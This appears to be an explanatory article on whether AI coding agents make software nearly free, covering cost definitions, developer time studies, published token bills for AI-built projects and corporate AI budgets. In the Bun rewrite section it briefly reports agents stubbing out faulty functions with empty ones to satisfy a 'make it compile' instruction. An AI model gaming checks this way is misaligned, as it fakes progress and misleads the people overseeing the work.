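# Does generative AI make software production nearly free? The falling cost of code and the cost of quality, testing and operations

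## What does it cost to make and run software?

Software is a set of instructions that a computer follows. Programmers, or developers, write them as source code, text in a language such as Python or Java that other programs convert into a form the machine can run. Most of the cost of making software is people's time, because the work uses no raw material and very little manufacturing. Since 2022, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) has written a growing share of this code. Some people conclude that software now costs almost nothing to produce, and others reply that writing code was never the main expense, but the two groups often mean different things by "cost".

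### Four meanings of "cost"

Economists call the cost of producing one more unit of something its marginal cost. For software the figure depends on the unit.

The marginal cost of a copy of a program was close to zero long before AI. Once a company has finished a word processor, another million people can download it for the price of the bandwidth. Software that runs on the maker's own servers is a partial exception because each additional user takes up some computing power, though usually not much.

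The cost of a line of code is the time a developer takes to write it plus, with an AI tool, a charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. This is the cost that AI has reduced most visibly.

The cost of an accepted software change includes drafting and reviewing it, as well as drafting and reviewing the attempts that were rejected. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool drafts a change for $1, a colleague spends $30 worth of time reviewing each draft, and half the drafts are rejected. Each accepted change then costs $62 on average, of which drafting accounts for $2.

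Life-cycle cost is the total cost of a piece of software from the first idea until its owner switches it off. A program written for one afternoon's use has almost no life-cycle cost beyond the writing, while a payroll system may incur costs for decades. People who have built a small tool for themselves and people who run a bank's systems can therefore disagree about whether software is nearly free and both be right about their own case.

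### One change, from idea to retirement

Suppose customers of an online shop want to download their invoices as PDF files. Adding this feature would involve the usual stages of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes most of them in its account of how developers work on GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code.

Before anyone writes code, people decide what to build. A product manager weighs the request against others, a designer works out where a button goes, and an accountant may have to say what the law requires on an invoice. Their decisions go into an issue, a written description of the task. The cost so far is salaries, many of them for people who aren't developers. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly lists the old obstacles to shipping software, at this stage and later ones, as product decisions,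 design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes.

A developer then takes on the issue, opens a separate branch of the code to avoid disturbing colleagues' work, reads the existing invoice code and writes the new part. The developer periodically records a commit, a saved and reversible set of changes with a short description. The expense is the developer's time and, where an AI tool helps, tokens, since recording a commit costs almost nothing.

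When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. In code review, someone else reads the change, asks questions and eventually approves it. Review also takes up the developer's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of the developer's active attention per change between sending it for review and submitting it.

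A continuous integration system builds the software with a proposed change and runs the tests. The company pays for the machine time, and somebody has to write the tests. If a test fails, somebody also has to find out whether the change or the test is at fault.

After approval, the change joins the main code and goes out in a release, a version that users can get. A small web shop may release within minutes. A bank may need sign-off from security and compliance staff, and a phone app has to go through an app store.

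Once the invoice button is in operation, the shop pays for servers, storage and tools that detect faults, and its support staff answer customers who cannot open the file. If the feature breaks at the end of the month, when customers want their invoices, the shop has an incident, a failure that someone has to respond to, possibly at night.

The button needs maintenance for as long as it exists. For example, tax rules may change, a component that produces the PDFs may turn out to have a security hole, or a new phone may display the page badly. Each time, a developer, often not the original one, has to understand the old code before changing it. This takes longer if the original developer left technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes slower and more expensive.

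Bhati notes that only the bill for the AI model is easy to see. The other costs come from repeated attempts, isolated test machines, continuous integration minutes, security scans, reviewers' attention, rework and incidents, and usually sit in different budgets.

### How much of the work is writing code?

Estimates of the share of time developers spend writing code range from about a tenth to more than half, largely because researchers and companies count different things as writing code.

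The best-documented low figure for the share of time developers spend coding comes from Microsoft. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 6,000 of the company's developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on sixteen activities in the previous working week. The 484 who answered, in June and July 2024, spent about 11% of the week coding new features, 12% on communication and meetings, 9% on debugging (finding and fixing faults), 6% on designing systems and 5% on review. The 11% is a narrow count because it excludes writing tests and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covered one company, had a response rate of 8%, relied on memory and took place during a security drive. The developers also said they would spend only about 20% of their ideal week coding, a result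 less sensitive to these weaknesses.

The most quoted figure for the share of developers' working time spent on coding is 16%, from a survey by the market research firm IDC about 2024. Danshyna (2025), in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, lists all the shares: 16% application development, 14% writing requirements and tests, 13% security, 12% each for continuous integration and delivery, for deployment and for monitoring applications, 11% monitoring infrastructure and 10% user experience. These add up to 100% without meetings or code review, so the 16% is a share of the time spent on the listed tasks, not of the whole working week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) treats the 16% in Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) as independent confirmation, but Atlassian, a maker of software for development teams, credits its number to IDC, so both figures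 come from the same measurement.

Other surveys find that developers spend about 30% of their time writing code. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, with results from 2019, reports that writing or improving code takes 32% of the week. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) reports 29% among 21 developers at the software company SAP, compared with 17% for meetings, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests. That sample is very small, and the figures are again self-reported.

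Software that records developers' activity doesn't rely on their memory. According to the *Global Code Time Report*, which uses a vendor's data from inside code editors, the median developer actively codes for less than an hour a day and spends about another 41 minutes on other work in the editor, such as reading code. But this software misses time spent thinking about code away from the keyboard.

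At the other end, *Knowledge Activation* cites a survey in which coding, defined to include related activities such as debugging and refactoring, takes more than 60% of working time. It also cites observations of 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours, in which understanding existing code took about 58% of the time. Understanding is hard to classify because developers read code in order to write it, and an AI tool that writes the new code may or may not remove the need to read the existing code. Estimates for review vary for similar reasons, from Microsoft's 5% to the 10–15% that *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) takes from earlier research.

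About 30% is a reasonable middle estimate for writing code in a fairly ordinary sense, but it is not a precise measurement.

### The share that goes to maintenance

Estimates of the split between building and maintaining software still rely on studies from the mainframe era. In 1978, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published a survey of 120 organisations, 69 of which replied. Maintenance and enhancement took about half of staff time. Lientz and Swanson found much the same in a larger survey of 487 data-processing departments, published in 1980. Robert Glass, in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2002), put maintenance at 40 to 80% of software costs, with an average of 60%, and that became the standard rule of thumb.

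These numbers call for some caution because the early surveys rest on managers' estimates and covered business systems very different from a modern web service. The owner of a web service may release changes every day and never reach a point where development ends and maintenance begins. Maintenance also includes more than repair. In the survey that Lientz and Swanson published in 1980, about 42% of maintenance effort went into improvements that users had requested, and only about a fifth into correcting errors. Much of the maintenance in the old studies was therefore writing new code for existing systems, which AI tools can speed up as they can other coding.

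Sonar's figures from 2019 are lower, with 19% of developers' time spent on maintenance, 12% on testing and 4% on security, but maintenance rises to 32% in organisations with more than 500 developers. These are shares of a working week, while the earlier figures are shares of a system's lifetime cost, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. In both, existing code accounts for a large cost, which tends to grow with the amount of code.

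### What free code could save

Suppose, as an illustration, that writing the code accounts for 30 of every 100 dollars that a piece of software costs over its life. If writing the code becomes free and nothing else changes, the same software costs 70 dollars, so cheaper code can save at most 30%. A company that still spends 100 dollars can then buy 100/70, or about 1.43, times as much software.

More generally, if writing code has a share *s* of the cost and its price falls to 1/*k* of what it was, the total cost falls to (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of what it was, and the same budget buys 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as much software. This is Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who showed in 1967 how little it helps to speed up one part of a computer if the other parts stay slow. Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25–35% of the life cycle and uses the law to conclude that doubling the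 speed of coding improves the whole by at most 15–25%. For those shares, the formula gives 14–21%. The table shows how many times as much software a fixed budget buys for three values of *s* from the range in the time studies.

| Share of writing in total cost | Writing at half the price | Writing at a tenth of the price | Writing free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
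| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Even if writing code makes up 60% of the cost, a generous estimate, making it free would yield two and a half times as much software for the same money. That is a large gain, but the software would still be far from free. In every row, cutting the price of writing code from a tenth of its original level to zero adds little, because by then most of the money goes to other work.

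The time studies may overstate the share of software costs that goes to writing code, because they cover only developers. If developers' pay makes up half of a product's budget and they spend 30% of their time writing code, then writing code takes 15% of the budget. If that work became free, the same budget would buy 1.18 times as much software.

This calculation assumes that the other 70 dollars stay the same. They could shrink if AI also makes testing or operations cheaper, or grow if cheap code means more code to review and run. An increase of 43%, from 70 dollars to 100, would wipe out the whole saving. Demirer and colleagues find a similar ceiling in a formal model, in which unlimited code yields a limited gain as long as the stages complement one another.

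### Three generations of AI coding tools

How many of the 100 dollars AI can affect depends on the tool, and Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations. Autocomplete tools, which spread after GitHub Copilot launched in June 2022, suggest the next few lines while a developer types, and they help only with writing code. Agents that work alongside the developer arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, then watches and approves as the agent edits several files, runs the program and its tests, and tries again after a failure. Agents that work alone followed within months, including GitHub's own in May 2025. A developer can assign such an agent an issue and come back later to a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues classify these agents as able to take over every step up to the pull request, but not the release. The line between the two kinds of agent has since blurred,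 because tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

Professional developers now commonly use AI agents to write code. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 of them between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that agents had written 47% of their work code in the previous month, while they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% alone. The shares exceed 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Use varied widely. About 22% of developers had agents generate more than four-fifths of their code, while those who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote an average of 38% by hand.

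This also makes the time studies dated, since most describe 2024 or earlier. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers across two rounds of questions, and by the second round 82% said they spent less time writing code than before. On average, developers reported spending less time on five of the six tasks in the questionnaire, the exception being reviewing. These answers are impressions rather than measured times, but if they are roughly right, writing code already takes up less of the working week than the older surveys suggest, and free code would save correspondingly less.

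## Why do people say that code is now nearly free?

The claim comes mostly from experienced developers describing their own work with AI agents. They all report that an agent can now write in hours what used to take days or weeks, but they mean different things when they say costs have collapsed.

### The case and its authors

In December 2025 Martin Alderson, who had built software for nearly 20 years, argued that agents had cut the labour cost of a typical project by about 90%. His example is an internal company tool. A small team used to take about a month to set up automatic testing and release, build the core services, add the pages and charts, write some tests and ship the result. An agent can now do nearly all of this in a few hours, though the whole project still takes a week because the thinking takes as long as before. Alderson adds that one or two people also need far fewer meetings,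 tickets and handovers than a team does.

Going from a month to a week saves only about 75%, so the rest of the 90% has to come from the smaller team. For example, if three people used to work for four weeks and one person now works for one, labour falls from 12 person-weeks to 1, or by 92%. Alderson's figure is a judgement from experience, and he doesn't measure any projects. His example also starts after somebody has partly worked out how to organise the data and ends when the tool ships. It therefore covers the cost of the accepted changes that make up a first version, but not the cost of maintaining the tool for years.

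The writer and programmer Paul Ford (2026), in his New York Times essay *The A.I. Disruption We’ve Been Waiting for Has Arrived*, describes two jobs he did with Anthropic's Claude Code. He rebuilt his personal website, which he would have paid someone $25,000 to do, and he turned a large, messy data set into something a friend could easily explore. In 2021 he would have charged $350,000 for the data job, a price that assumed a product manager, a designer and two engineers working for four to six months, plus maintenance. Now, when his prompts work out, he can do this kind of work on a $200-a-month subscription.

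The $350,000 pays for most of a life cycle, including people who don't write code, while the $200 pays only for the AI tool. Ford estimates that he spends about half an hour a day on his side projects, or 15 hours a month. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that time is worth $2,250, about eleven times the price of the subscription. The gap is still enormous, but a friend is also less demanding than a company that wants guarantees and support. Ford concedes that the software he makes for himself is not as good as custom work by professionals, though he thinks it will be fine for many users. He also has a stake in this, since he has spent the last few years helping to build an AI software platform.

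Simon Willison, a developer who writes a widely read blog about AI-assisted programming, makes a narrower claim in *Writing code is cheap now* (February 2026). Most developers used to need a full day or more to produce a few hundred lines of clean, tested code. Companies therefore planned carefully before committing that time, and developers constantly decided whether an extra test or a tidier design was worth another hour. Willison argues that agents make many of those decisions obsolete, and advises developers to give an agent even the tasks that don't seem worth doing, since the worst outcome is some wasted tokens.

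Willison is writing about the cost of a line of code. He calls new code "almost free" but says good code costs "significantly more than that". He defines good code as code that works and has been confirmed to work, solves the right problem, handles errors sensibly, stays simple, has tests and up-to-date documentation, is secure, and leaves room for later changes. Agents help with most of these, but the developer still has substantial work to do. Confirming that code works is part of the cost of an accepted change, while keeping it simple and documented mainly affects the cost of maintenance.

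Kent Beck, who created the extreme programming method of software development, calls the trend "programming deflation". He assumes that AI keeps reducing the cost, skill and time that software requires, and asks why anyone would write a program today if it will be cheaper tomorrow. In ordinary deflation, people put off spending, which weakens the economy and pushes prices down further. Beck expects programming to avoid this because trying an idea now costs so little that people will not bother to wait, and because cheaper programming helps developers build better programming tools. He also expects most of the cheap code to be terrible. Understanding, judgement and the ability to fit many pieces together would then become the scarce resources. His argument, like Willison's, is mainly about the cost of writing code.

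The boldest version of the claim covers the whole software life cycle. In a September 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the developer Laurie Voss writes that the cost of writing code has collapsed and that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating it are following. Voss openly assumes that these costs will collapse too. Even then, the cost of finding out what people want and defining it precisely would remain for every piece of software.

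### Three projects with published bills

Estimates from memory are hard to check, but the developers of three large projects in 2026 published what they paid for tokens, or would have paid at list price. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a new compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes a substitute for a popular framework for building websites. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes translating a large program from one programming language into another. All three used versions of Claude. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Faulkner works for the internet company Cloudflare.

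| Project | Token bill | Duration | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | just under $20,000 | two weeks | no hours given; mostly spent on tests and feedback for the agents |
| Next.js substitute (vinext) | about $1,100 | under a week | one engineer |
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | about $165,000 at list price | 11 days | one engineer, plus later work by the team |

Carlini ran 16 agents in parallel over nearly 2,000 sessions. Whenever an agent finished a task, a simple loop started it on the next one, and the agents avoided duplicate work by claiming tasks in a shared folder. They had no internet access. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, which cost about 20 cents each. It can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

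The compiler also has serious gaps. It relies on GCC, a free C compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but did not fully succeed. He designed the project to test what the model could barely do, so the comparison with GCC is a little unfair. Still, the $20,000 project produced a worse compiler than GCC, which is free. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler technology LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), one of the review's main points is that AI has automated implementation, which makes design and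 stewardship more important.

Cloudflare wanted a version of Next.js that would run easily on its own servers, and an earlier attempt there had failed. Faulkner, an engineering manager, spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then ran more than 800 sessions. Agents wrote almost all of the code, and other agents reviewed it. Some of the changes they proposed were wrong, and Faulkner regularly had to correct their course. After a week, the replacement, vinext, covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers developers. It also built one small test application up to four times as fast as Next.js, though that figure covers only the build step.

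Vinext looks cheap partly because its reported cost leaves out Faulkner's pay. If a manager costs a hypothetical $200,000 a year, a week costs about $3,800, more than three times the token bill. Even the two together are far less than it would cost to employ a team for the months or years that Faulkner thinks it would have needed. But vinext was less than a week old when he announced it, had not been tested with meaningful traffic at scale, and could not yet prepare pages in advance for sites with static content. One customer was already using it on a government test site. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* calls it a "use-at-own-risk" project and notes that this warning appears midway through the announcement.

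The Bun rewrite is the strongest of the three demonstrations because its result replaced software that many people already used. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, with about 64 instances running at the peak. One instance translated each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults.

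At first none of the code worked, and one round of checks listed about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents had been told to make everything compile, and they began replacing faulty functions with empty ones until Sumner changed their instructions. He merged the new version after all of Bun's tests passed on six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted. The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs, uses less memory and runs 2–5% faster. Anthropic began shipping Claude Code on the new version in June.

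Sumner estimates that the same work by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. At a hypothetical $200,000 each, that would have cost $600,000. The tokens cost a little over a quarter of that, a large saving but less than Alderson's 90%. The $165,000 covers only the tokens used up to the merge and excludes Sumner's time, 11 later rounds of security review, repairs to the regressions and the continuing work to make the translated code more like ordinary Rust. However, Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic sells tokens at a margin, so its own cost was lower than the list price.

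### Ready-made specifications and tests

All three projects reproduced the behaviour of something that already existed. The C language has a detailed definition and decades of programs to try a compiler on. Next.js has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, some of which Faulkner copied into the new project. For Bun, the old program served as the specification. Its test suite makes over a million checks and is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it could test the Rust version unchanged.

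With these tests, an agent could write code, check it, read the errors and try again without a person judging every result. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. When the agents tried to compile Linux, which amounts to one enormous test, all 16 got stuck on the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. He solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, which showed where the faults were. Few projects have a finished, trustworthy version of the same product to check their work against.

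Most companies start with a request such as the invoice download for the online shop. No existing test can show whether the button is right, because people first have to decide what it should do. The published bills leave out much of the work that made the projects possible. The makers of Next.js spent years defining how it behaves and writing the tests, and the Bun team did the same for its own program. The bills can fairly be read as the cost of producing another version of a program after somebody has paid to specify and test the first.

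Faulkner writes that the approach would not work nearly as well if any one of four things were missing: a well-documented target, a comprehensive test suite, a solid tool to build on and a model able to handle the complexity. Gergely concludes that a team that wants to repeat the Bun rewrite needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the work will go. He expects most such projects to cost less than $165,000.

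Agents can also build software that has no finished model to copy, but the one such project with a published bill was expensive. Spawn is an online game whose players change its world by describing what they want. In October 2026 Willison described an account by its maker, Jacob Sansbury, of agents developing the game autonomously and releasing changes every hour. About 60% of the work starts from errors in the running game, bug reports, odd log entries or feature requests, so the project relies largely on players' experience where Bun relied on a test suite. The tokens cost over $3 million a month, 30 times the payroll. Willison finds it hard to imagine using this approach for software where failures matter more.

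### Latent demand

Cheaper code need not mean less spending on code. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Alderson gives the example of electric lighting, which reduced sales of candles and gas lamps but led people to use far more artificial light. He believes that software has the same latent demand, meaning wants that people don't act on at current prices. Organisations run important processes on hundreds of spreadsheets. If an agency quotes $50,000 to turn one into a proper application, only the essential ones are worth converting, but at $5,000 many more are.

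Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and the price falls to 1/*k* of its old level, purchases are multiplied by *k*^*e* and spending by *k*^(*e* − 1). In Alderson's example, *k* is 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers commission about 3.2 times as many applications and spend 68% less. With an elasticity of 1, they commission ten times as many and spend the same. With 1.5, they commission about 32 times as many and spend 3.2 times as much. Beck describes the same two forces acting on jobs, with machines replacing programmers while cheaper programs create more work for them. He advises against betting on either.

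The size of the price drop matters as much as the elasticity. Alderson's tenfold drop applies to the price of building an application, and at an elasticity of 1.5 it would more than triple spending. Over a whole life cycle, free code might save only about 30%, which would raise spending by about 20% at the same elasticity. Latent demand should therefore be strongest for small tools that need little upkeep once written.

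Developers' own examples fit this pattern. Ford mentions a friend at an immigration charity who needs countless clicks to produce essential reports, and small businesses that lose orders because they run everything by email. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, describes a small tool that took about three hours of his attention over two days. He would not have bothered to write it by hand, which would have taken weeks. In a much larger example, the Bun rewrite, Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing the bugs one by one. AI made the rewrite far cheaper than it would have been by hand, but compared with that alternative it led to $165,000 of extra work at list price.

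The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that the cost of code is all that holds back demand for software. His *AI, tools and transformation* argues that the hard part is knowing that a tool is needed, since many problems are hidden inside other work and the right solution is seldom obvious. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed ones that had not found quite the right problem or approach. This objection applies more to new products for strangers than to tools that people make for themselves, since someone like Ford's friend already knows which report takes too many clicks. Voss, who sees no limit to demand, largely agrees with Evans that it is hard to discover what to build, and expects that discovery to become the whole job.

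### Where is the flood of cheap software?

In September 2025, the developer Mike Judge objected that if code were nearly free, cheap programs should be everywhere. He asked "where is the flood of shovelware?", meaning low-quality software that people turn out in bulk, in a passage that Walker reproduces in *thought 921*. Judge expected a boom in small independent apps, websites and games, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online games shop.

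Searls published his reply the same month and offered his own small tool as an example of the missing shovelware. He suspects that far fewer developers were using AI tools seriously than the large technology companies implied. He argues that an assistant that completes lines improves productivity much less than an agent that builds something and checks that it works. Judge's question also came before the improvement in Claude Code that Ford dates to November 2025. According to Willison, the number of new GitHub repositories, where developers store a project's code, doubled during 2026 to 30.3 million a month. Many repositories never become products, so this growth is only a partial answer to the objection.

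In a follow-up, *AI agents are starting to eat SaaS*, Alderson argues that companies are building tools for themselves that they would once have rented. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet for a regular fee. Alderson now builds internal dashboards himself without considering a commercial product, and has seen teams respond to a price rise by asking whether they could make what they need. A tool built for one company can leave out features that only other customers want. It also never appears in an app shop, so nobody outside the company can count it. Talk Python's podcast episode *Hyper-Personal Software with Python* (2026) describes the same trend in large companies, where small teams are building tools that would never have been a priority.

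Alderson's evidence is a few cases he has seen himself, and he calls the change very early. His explanation can account for the missing flood of software, but because the tools are private, it is hard to confirm except indirectly, through software vendors' sales. He limits his claim to companies with some technical ability and to fairly simple tools. He does not expect agents to replace payment systems, services that must almost never fail, very large databases or products that connect many organisations. He says agents also make maintenance much easier, for example by replacing outdated components and explaining old code to newcomers. But he still expects companies to need more operations staff, and perhaps whole new teams, to look after what they have built.

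## What do the AI coding tools themselves cost?

A typical developer's use of AI agents at work costs far less than the demonstration projects did, usually a few hundred dollars a month at most. Several large companies still overspent in 2026, even though many token prices fell that year, because of how vendors charge and how agents work.

### Subscriptions and prices per token

One of the two ways vendors sell coding tools is by subscription, with a flat fee for use up to a limit. For Claude, Nimbalyst's *Claude Code Pricing for Engineering Teams (2026 Guide)* lists individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, with higher limits on the more expensive plans. Companies can buy seats on similar terms. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each seat has an allowance that renews every five hours and every week, and the company can let its staff pay for use beyond that allowance.

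The other way is to pay for every token. This is often called API pricing, after the interface through which a customer's programs reach the model. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost five times as much as input tokens, which it reads. Repeated input costs a fraction of the normal price because the vendor keeps recently processed text in a temporary store, or cache. The table shows Anthropic's list prices per million tokens. Opus is its main line for demanding work, and Fable is a more expensive line for the hardest tasks.

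| Model | Price as of | Input | Output | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | $15 | $75 | $1.50 |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

The Opus 4.1 prices come from Anthropic's price list at the time, and the Fable 5.2 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, compares the three models in between. Customers can also pay double the price for a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

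A subscription caps what a customer spends, while token billing has no cap unless someone sets one. Large companies have been moving to token billing. Nimbalyst lists Anthropic's Enterprise plan at $20 a seat plus all usage at API prices. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new models at higher API prices and took steps to hold enterprise customers to those prices, ending very large discounts. He suspects they could do this because customers had come to value coding agents enough to pay. Anthropic's head of growth, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic more than doubles its public estimate* (2026), gave another reason that month, saying that people were using their subscriptions far more and that the plans "weren't built for this".

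### Why agents use so many tokens

An assistant answering a question about code reads the question and perhaps a file or two, then replies. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, running the tests or trying again after an error. Each step is a new request to the model, and Claude Code sends the whole conversation so far with every request, so the early steps are billed again with each later one.

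Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more, 500 of which the agent writes itself. Over *n* steps, the model reads a total of 20,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. That is 3.45 million tokens for a 50-step job, compared with 20,000 for an assistant that answers once. At Opus 5.5 prices, where saving new text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, the agent's job costs about $1.76 and the single answer about 9 cents. Without the cache, the job would cost $14.30. A 100-step job costs $4.43, two and a half times as much as a 50-step job, because the model rereads a longer conversation in the second half.

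Real sessions also involve many steps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of developers working with agents on public projects and found that about 229,000 developer requests led to 2 million agent actions, or nearly nine per request. Agents also waste some of their work. Bhati describes a study by Wu, Anderson and Guha that gave five models problems of equal difficulty in four programming languages. Token use varied substantially by language, partly because the agents wrote code that did not compile in the less familiar languages and reworked solutions that already passed. In SWE-Marathon, a test of very long tasks, each run used 27.2 million tokens on average, yet no setup succeeded on more than 30% of its first attempts.

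Anthropic's documentation lists other ways a bill can grow. Anthropic bills the text a model produces while reasoning as output, and this text can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request. A team of agents that plan their work separately uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session, because each agent keeps its own conversation. For customers who pay by the token, the cached conversation normally expires after five minutes. A developer who takes a longer break during a session of 120,000 tokens then pays about 60 cents to send the next message to Opus 5.5, compared with about 2 cents to reread the conversation from the cache.

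### Spending per developer

Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150–250 per developer per month, according to Anthropic's documentation, and 90% of users stay below $30 a day. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* listed averages of $6 a day and roughly $50–60 a month. The higher numbers appeared in April 2026. According to Briefs, a business newsletter, Anthropic said that it had not raised its prices and that the new figure was more accurate because it reflected actual usage. Some of the increase may therefore correct an old estimate that was too low.

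Spending varies widely between users. According to Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), enterprise users who do not write code spend an average of under $75 a month, while the top 5% of enterprise users of Claude Code spend about 20 times that amount, which would be close to $1,500. Amplifying, a website that collects statistics on Claude Code, points out that this compares the heaviest users with an average and tells us little about a typical developer.

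AI tools at Uber cost between $500 and $2,000 per engineer per month in early 2026, according to *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The highest figure, around $7,500 per employee per month, is an estimate for the most enthusiastic firms from Ramp, which can see what businesses buy through its corporate cards and payment software. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites this estimate. It covers all kinds of AI and only a small group of companies, so it can't be used as an estimate for coding tools in general.

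### Budgets that ran out

The best-documented overrun is at Uber, which gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025. Four months later its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told management that the company had used up its entire 2026 budget for AI tools. By then 95% of engineers used AI coding tools every month, and AI was writing 70% of the code they committed. Huxiu estimates the four-month bill at $24 million, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. At that rate a full year would cost $72 million, about 2% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Uber could afford the bill, but its planners had badly underestimated usage. In June, shortly after a senior executive said that productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the expense, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month.

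Other employers reacted similarly. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports limits at Meta and AT&T and the end of an Amazon leaderboard that had ranked employees by token use. Microsoft introduced limits in August, according to *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for* (Moore, 2026). In October a leaked memo suggested that the consulting firm Accenture would pay centrally for only $29 of Claude per person per month and charge the rest to client or project budgets. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month, and Accenture denies having set a firm limit, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). Large companies also send routine requests to cheaper models and only the hardest ones to the most expensive, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

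The most extreme reported bill has the weakest evidence. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month, so this client would have accounted for nearly a fifth of an average month's revenue. The account is hard to believe without the client's name or a second source.

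These bills are an imperfect measure of how many tokens the work needs. Amazon had ranked employees by token use, and Meta had counted AI use in performance reviews. When an employer rewards token use and pays the bill, employees will use some tokens on work that nobody needs.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Vonk reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 does most jobs about as well as Fable 5.1, which was only a few weeks old at the time, though its input and output tokens cost 60% less. Opus 4.1, the top Opus model a year earlier, had cost almost four times as much as Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) gives a similar comparison for coding. The same site, iClarified, reported that OpenAI had halved its API prices with two of its GPT-6 models. But some prices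 go up. Besides the increases in April, *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the introductory prices of Google's Gemini 4 Argon were due to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December.

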